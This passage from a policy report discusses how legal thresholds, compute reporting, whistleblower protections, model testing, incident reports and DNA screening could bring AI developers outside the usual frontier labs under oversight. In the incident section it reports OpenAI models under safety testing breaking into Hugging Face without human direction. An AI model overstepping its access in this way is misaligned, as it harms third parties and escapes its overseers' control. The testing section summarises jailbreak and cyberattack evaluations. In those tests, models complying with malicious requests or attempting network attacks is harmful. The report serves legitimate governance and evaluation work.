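Appenzeller and Perault also favour revenue, but because they want to spare start-ups the cost of compliance. They write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups. They cite cut-offs of $5 million in a Colorado proposal, which they think is too low, $100 billion in a Texas proposal, and $550 billion in a federal bill on online markets. Jane Street made $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so even four such quarters would leave it below the Texas cut-off. OpenAI and Anthropic were also far below that cut-off when the article appeared in May 2025.

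Rules triggered by company size can't sensibly cover the Raleigh drug-discovery firm. Its grants have averaged about $2.6 million a year, so even the Colorado cut-off would probably miss it, and a cut-off low enough to include it would also cover restaurants and dental practices. Size is also a poor guide to what such a firm could do. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would.

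A law would have to regulate an activity to reach small firms, as Illinois did with face data long before Clearview existed. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their proposal does not cover dangerous systems that are behind the frontier. They suggest a separate set of company rules if only a manageable number of firms develop systems with, for example, biological-weapons risks, but admit they have no very good answer if such systems spread widely.

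### How a named list ages

A list of companies is the simplest trigger to apply, but it can become outdated after it is written. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) described the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 as the most significant AI technology companies in the world. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

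How well the Seoul list still covers the leading developers depends on how many of them are counted. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had built the ten most capable models in Epoch AI's *Models*, and both had signed in Seoul. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked seven leading labs that month: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), China's Moonshot, Z.AI (Zhipu.ai in the Seoul list) and Google. Only Moonshot was not among the original sixteen signatories.

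The list of companies that signed in Seoul covers open-weight models much less well. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Xiaomi highest among open-weight models, and none of the four companies had signed.

| Group of developers | Number | Missing from the original list | Missing after the 2025 additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of Epoch AI's top ten models, September 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
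| Artificial Analysis's top seven labs, September 2026 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Makers of the leading open-weight models, June 2026 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| All of these, without double counting | 10 | 4 | 3 |

Leaving even one company off the list can matter a lot. Moonshot is absent, but Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which covers a test of professional work, gives its Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 1,856, against 1,866 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The margin of error is about 26 points, so the two are effectively tied. Alibaba is also absent from the company list, although miHoYo built its game agents on Alibaba's Qwen models. The list therefore left out several of the companies whose models outside developers build on.

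The list of signatories also still included companies that had become less important. Ten of the original sixteen were not among Artificial Analysis's seven leading labs in September 2026. One of the ten, Inflection AI, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. Signing also did not guarantee that a company would publish a safety policy. METR found twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, all of them signatories, but the other eight of the twenty signatories had none, including all three Chinese companies.

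### The objections to company rules

A trigger wide enough to catch Jane Street would impose paperwork on firms with harmless models. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, calls this a "compliance tax" and adds that it makes an exceptional set of rules less targeted. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) suggests that a law could reduce the burden by exempting some groups, giving others lighter duties, or releasing a company whose model had run for months without adding to a particular risk. A trading firm might only have to state each year what kinds of model it had trained, with further duties if one of them was general-purpose.

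Companies could also split themselves up to keep each part's spending below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that laws have long dealt with this. Banking rules, for example, can treat businesses under common control as one. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

That second reply is weaker for outside developers, whose corporate ties can be loose without any intention to evade. A common-control test would group DeepSeek with High-Flyer, but it might not group IQuest with Ubiquant or Anuttacon with miHoYo, because those two reported links are through founders.

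Accounting rules also leave loopholes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could hide much of their work if regulators let them leave out discarded experiments, but it recommends leaving out openly available resources. That is fair to a start-up that builds on an open Alibaba model it didn't pay to train, but it also lets a company acquire most of a model's ability at almost no recorded cost.

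Both approaches are hard to apply to foreign developers, because a government's power over them depends mostly on whether they do business in its territory. Company triggers are also harder to verify. Meituan published LongCat-2.0's parameter and token counts, so anyone can estimate its training compute. But miHoYo publishes little about its finances, so an American regulator would struggle to find out whether it had spent $500 million or $5 billion on AI last year.

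Short lists and high thresholds remain politically attractive for good reasons. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. Ball argued that a government could oversee so few firms without hiring many more staff, but would struggle to see what smaller developers were doing. Legislators can also promise start-ups that the law won't apply to them. Each additional industry brings new opponents, and a law covering ten companies is worth more than a broader bill that never passes. This helps explain why outside developers tend to be left out.

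Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, see company rules as a foundation that needs other measures too. They warn that licences could favour established companies and that internal safety procedures could turn into box-ticking. They also think company rules work badly for open-weight models, where nobody is clearly responsible for what happens after release.

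### Combining the triggers

A law that combines two conditions can bring in more outside developers if it joins them with "or", but not if it joins them with "and". California's heavier duties depend on a frontier model *and* revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would add AI spending. Each added condition shortens the list of companies with heavier duties, so none can bring in a trading firm that has no general model.

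Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hybrid in which one model above 10²⁶ FLOP, or one that cost at least $100 million in training compute, would bring the whole company under the rules. This would help regulate a company's smaller and in-house models. On the estimates above, it would not cover Meituan, and it would cover Jane Street only if the firm had used that much compute to train a single model.

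It would be better for a law to apply to any company that had either trained a general model above 10²⁵ FLOP or spent $1 billion in a year on AI computing. It would probably cover Meituan under the first condition, Jane Street under the second, and miHoYo under either if its plans go ahead. Because it would also cover harmless companies, the initial duty should be light, such as a yearly description of the company's models and their abilities. Test results could then be used to decide which companies have to do more. Arnold and Bernardo recommend pairing compute with capability tests, since capabilities track risk more closely. The law would have to require the tests, or companies would have an incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

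The first two conditions would still not cover the drug-discovery firm. A third could cover any developer, whatever its size, that trains a model to design toxic molecules or pathogens. It would also cover many university groups that predict toxicity to make medicines safer, so it would need to be narrowly defined and impose only very modest duties.

Any dollar amount in such a law would also go out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect company triggers to need fewer changes than model triggers, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. The Seoul list supports this for the very top of the field. But Ball also wrote in April 2025 that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper in roughly a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost $10 million in two years, and a fixed spending trigger would miss most of the companies able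 to afford it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that any threshold written into law must be open to change. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the spending thresholds, which is the wrong direction if AI keeps getting cheaper.

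## How could a government notice an outside developer in time?

A legal threshold based on compute or spending has no effect until officials learn that a company has crossed it. A trading firm or game studio may not realise that an AI law applies to it and has little reason to report itself. Officials could instead find out from chip sales, the firm's staff, tests of a published model, or an accident. The earlier signals leave more time to act but reveal less about what the model can do.

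### Chips, cloud contracts and customer checks

Training a large model takes a lot of chips. On the assumptions used earlier for XTX (10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, with 40% of that achieved), a company that wanted to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days would need

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 × 90) ≈ 32,000 chips.

A 10²⁵ FLOP training run would need about 3,200 chips. Few companies have that many, and their suppliers know which ones do. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A government could therefore get a fairly complete list of the companies able to train a large model by asking a handful of chip makers and cloud providers, though the list wouldn't show what any of them was training. For the big trading firms, it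 could start with press reports, which have already covered the cloud contracts of Jane Street and Hudson River Trading.

Cloud providers know somewhat more. They record the type of chip, the hours used, the network and the power draw, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable for oversight now. It cites classifiers that recognised AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, but that error rate could still produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs on a general-purpose cloud were AI training, and the classifier mislabelled 5% of both training and other jobs, it would flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 others.

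Under customer checks, a cloud provider would find out who owns and runs a company that rents many chips, and what it wants them for, much as a bank does with a new account. In one proposal, providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This deals with most of the privacy objection. Trade secrecy is harder to protect, because CoreWeave supplies both Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, and neither will want to describe its plans to a company that also works for its rival. They might prefer to report directly to a government office.

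In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It had not adopted the rule when the administration changed a year later.

The nearest American equivalent now in force is an export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each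 operation. A chip that does 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second counts as 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 such chips. They would take more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

This rule could alert officials to miHoYo's or Meituan's use of foreign data centres, though that isn't its purpose. The Commerce Department bureau that issued it presents it as extending existing limits on chip shipments to remote use (BIS, 2026). It applies based on the customer's nationality, so it doesn't cover Jane Street. It also exempts commercial recommender systems.

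Cloud checks of any kind miss companies with their own data centres, such as XTX in Finland. Electricity use could reveal a large site, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as the financial modelling that trading firms ordinarily do. Counters built into the chips would be more precise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The drug-discovery company in Raleigh needed only one server, so none of these methods would have picked it up.

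### The American reporting scheme of 2023–2024

The United States briefly had a reporting scheme that applied in every industry. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of safety tests. The interim wording covered "any model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for biological models, so on its face it applied to a trading firm's price model as well as a chatbot.

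Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order defined this as a cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that capacity would take 100,000 of the chips assumed above, four times as many as XTX has. A 32,000-chip cluster, which could finish a 10²⁶ run in 90 days, would have been below this threshold, although its owner would have had to report the run itself.

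The department surveyed companies in 2024 and proposed in September to make the reports quarterly. It expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order, and no comparable federal scheme has replaced it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the scheme as showing that such reporting is feasible, but notes that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if companies had reason to mislead. The paperwork was surely manageable for 15 companies. Reviving the scheme with a lower cluster threshold would be the simplest way to start a conversation with a trading firm, because the firm would have to report its cluster whatever it was for.

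The threshold would soon go out of date, though. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a job that now takes 32,000 chips would take about 3,600 at the low rate. It would take about nine at the high rate, and at anything close to that rate counting chips would soon be pointless.

### While a model is in training

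The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and it requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Anyone who had estimated the compute of Meituan's LongCat-2.0 from its model card could check the list and ask why if the model was missing. This check would not be possible for a model whose developer had published nothing about it.

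Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, want the US government to require more disclosure about the most capable in-house models. They compare these models to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must handle under oversight even if they sell nothing to the public. Their proposal concerns frontier companies, which often announce a model long before they release it, as OpenAI did in 2025 with a model that had reached gold-medal standard in mathematics. The argument applies at least as well to a trading firm, which would have no reason to announce its models.

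Employees may know about dangers in a developer's model that its suppliers don't. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A frontier lab has whole teams of protected employees, but a trading firm that had just trained its first large language model might have none. If the firm's model falls outside the law's definition of a frontier model, the protection for employees doesn't apply to anyone there. Older whistleblower laws cover every industry, but they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and it is usually legal to train a dangerous model that no statute mentions.

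The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU extended its general whistleblower protections to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026. In the United States, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect workers who report a company's failure to deal with a substantial danger from AI. The bill is better designed for outside developers because it would apply whether or not the company is a frontier developer. This kind of protection costs little, and it exposes trade secrets only when somebody is worried enough to come forward. However, it relies on employees recognising the danger, and a game programmer who has watched an agent get steadily better at finding glitches may see that only as progress.

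### Testing models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a public institute can test it without the developer's permission. With closed models, testers depend on the developer's goodwill for access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days with a model before release, down from weeks.

Governments were slow to test DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic tested it in early 2025 and, as Adler recounts, found few if any guardrails on sensitive questions about biological weapons, though the model was not yet very capable in that field. The first American government evaluation appeared more than eight months after R1's release, by which time DeepSeek had released a successor. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.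 When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Later evaluations were much faster. CAISI, the American centre, took about five weeks to evaluate Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and about three to evaluate Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Release | Results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
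| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | A month at most |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 (assessment completed) | 22 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |

Independent tests are valuable partly because developers choose which benchmarks to publish. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) committed itself to a set of benchmarks in advance, including some that weren't public, and put the model about eight months behind. It used a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

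p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted this formula to all the results to give each model a single score, then rescaled the scores. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. An extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so with a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high (3^(460 ÷ 200)).

The assessment of Kimi K3 is the best example of a test that came in time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The two institutes tested the model on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never ran code of its own choosing on the target. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

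The institutes also asked K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5, and it completed the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies only to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

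Moonshot chose to leave a gap between launching its model and releasing the weights. Adler has suggested a legal minimum testing period for leading American systems. For open-weight models, even a week or two of testing before publication would help, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

However, the reassurance from such a test doesn't last long. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that outsiders couldn't check the new figures until the weights came out in November. Neither institute appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro by early December, and the American one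 had reportedly stopped publishing its research.

Public institutes also have to decide which models to test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the British institute picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking. The American centre has instructions to evaluate leading Chinese models. Neither approach favours testing models from a phone maker like Xiaomi or an institute with roots in a hedge fund. Yet Xiaomi reported 47.9 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the benchmark where K3 scored 32%. Different testers ran the two tests, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but Xiaomi's was high enough to justify an official test.

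None of the published DeepSeek and Kimi evaluations measured how much the models could help someone with biological weapons. Testing at release also can't find a model that its developer never releases. The small specialised models that worry biologists need different tests from the ones the institutes ran.

These tests are fairly cheap to run but can be more expensive to build. AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. But Axios reports that testing models on real, unpublished software flaws would cost an evaluator $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

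### Incident reports

An accident can reveal a model that nobody had tested. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models still undergoing safety tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human direction. A victim's investigation could expose an outside developer's unreleased model in the same way.

California requires its Office of Emergency Services to take reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from frontier developers, and to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. This helps, but the law defines these incidents in terms of frontier models, so an attack by a game studio's small coding agent wouldn't qualify. Victims also often can't tell whether an attack involved AI, let alone which model.

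Reporting rules triggered by harm cover more developers. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. An unusual series of these reports could alert officials to a new hacking ability before anyone knew its source. Incident reports are much less useful for biological weapons, because the first incident might be an epidemic.

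### Keeping the legal definitions current

SB 53 requires a review that could extend the law to more developers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consult academics, companies and open-source developers, and consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply. Simple definitions that outsiders can verify are preferable under the statute. The department appears not to have published any recommendations by early December 2026.

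In its review, the department might well propose a compute threshold below 10²⁶, since Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with models that used less. A lower threshold might also cover some large consumer companies. But the statute requires the department to keep the definitions aimed at models and developers "at the frontier" of AI, so a recommendation to cover a biology laboratory or a firm six months behind the leaders would be odd. Only the legislature can act on the department's recommendations.

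The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, though the Act sets no formula for this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites researchers who recommend reviewing the threshold regularly and raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP. That increase would reduce the Commission's workload, but on the estimates given earlier, LongCat-2.0 would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. Any review of a threshold should therefore count both the capable and the harmless models that a change would release from oversight.

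### Guarding the point of harm

Governments can also protect the places where a dangerous model would do damage. This works no matter who built the model, so governments don't have to find the developer first.

Someone who designs a virus or a protein toxin on a computer usually has to order the DNA. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, checks who the customer is, and has an expert look at any match. Screening takes away little privacy, because the company must see the sequence anyway to make it. Suppliers of screening software have begun to update it for proteins redesigned by AI, and each update protects against such designs whichever developer's AI produced them.

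Many large DNA suppliers have voluntarily screened orders for years. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered a replacement for that policy in May 2025, but the government missed its August deadline. Careful screening gives a company higher costs than its careless competitors, which is a good reason to make screening compulsory for all suppliers. Controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons give similar protection against a program like the one in Raleigh.

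In computer security, the equivalent is to fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Delaney and Acharya call the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and suggest giving security firms early access to the strongest models so they can find and fix flaws first. The firms' customers would still have to install the fixes.

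Rules can help get updates installed faster. In 2021 the American cybersecurity agency began ordering federal civilian agencies to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were already using, normally within two weeks. Extending such a deadline to hospitals would be expensive, because a hospital can't switch off a scanner or a ward's computers whenever an update arrives, and some old equipment no longer gets updates. Replacing that equipment with public money would also protect patients from human hackers, so it would be worth doing even if no outside developer ever built a dangerous model.

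These protections cover only routes to harm that someone has already identified and can block. Exchanges can pause trading when prices fall too fast, for example, but no comparable checkpoint exists for a platform that slowly shifts its users' opinions. A company that automates AI research in its own data centre doesn't have to order anything from a DNA supplier or break into anyone's network. To find out about that work, officials would still need a report from the company, a supplier or an employee.
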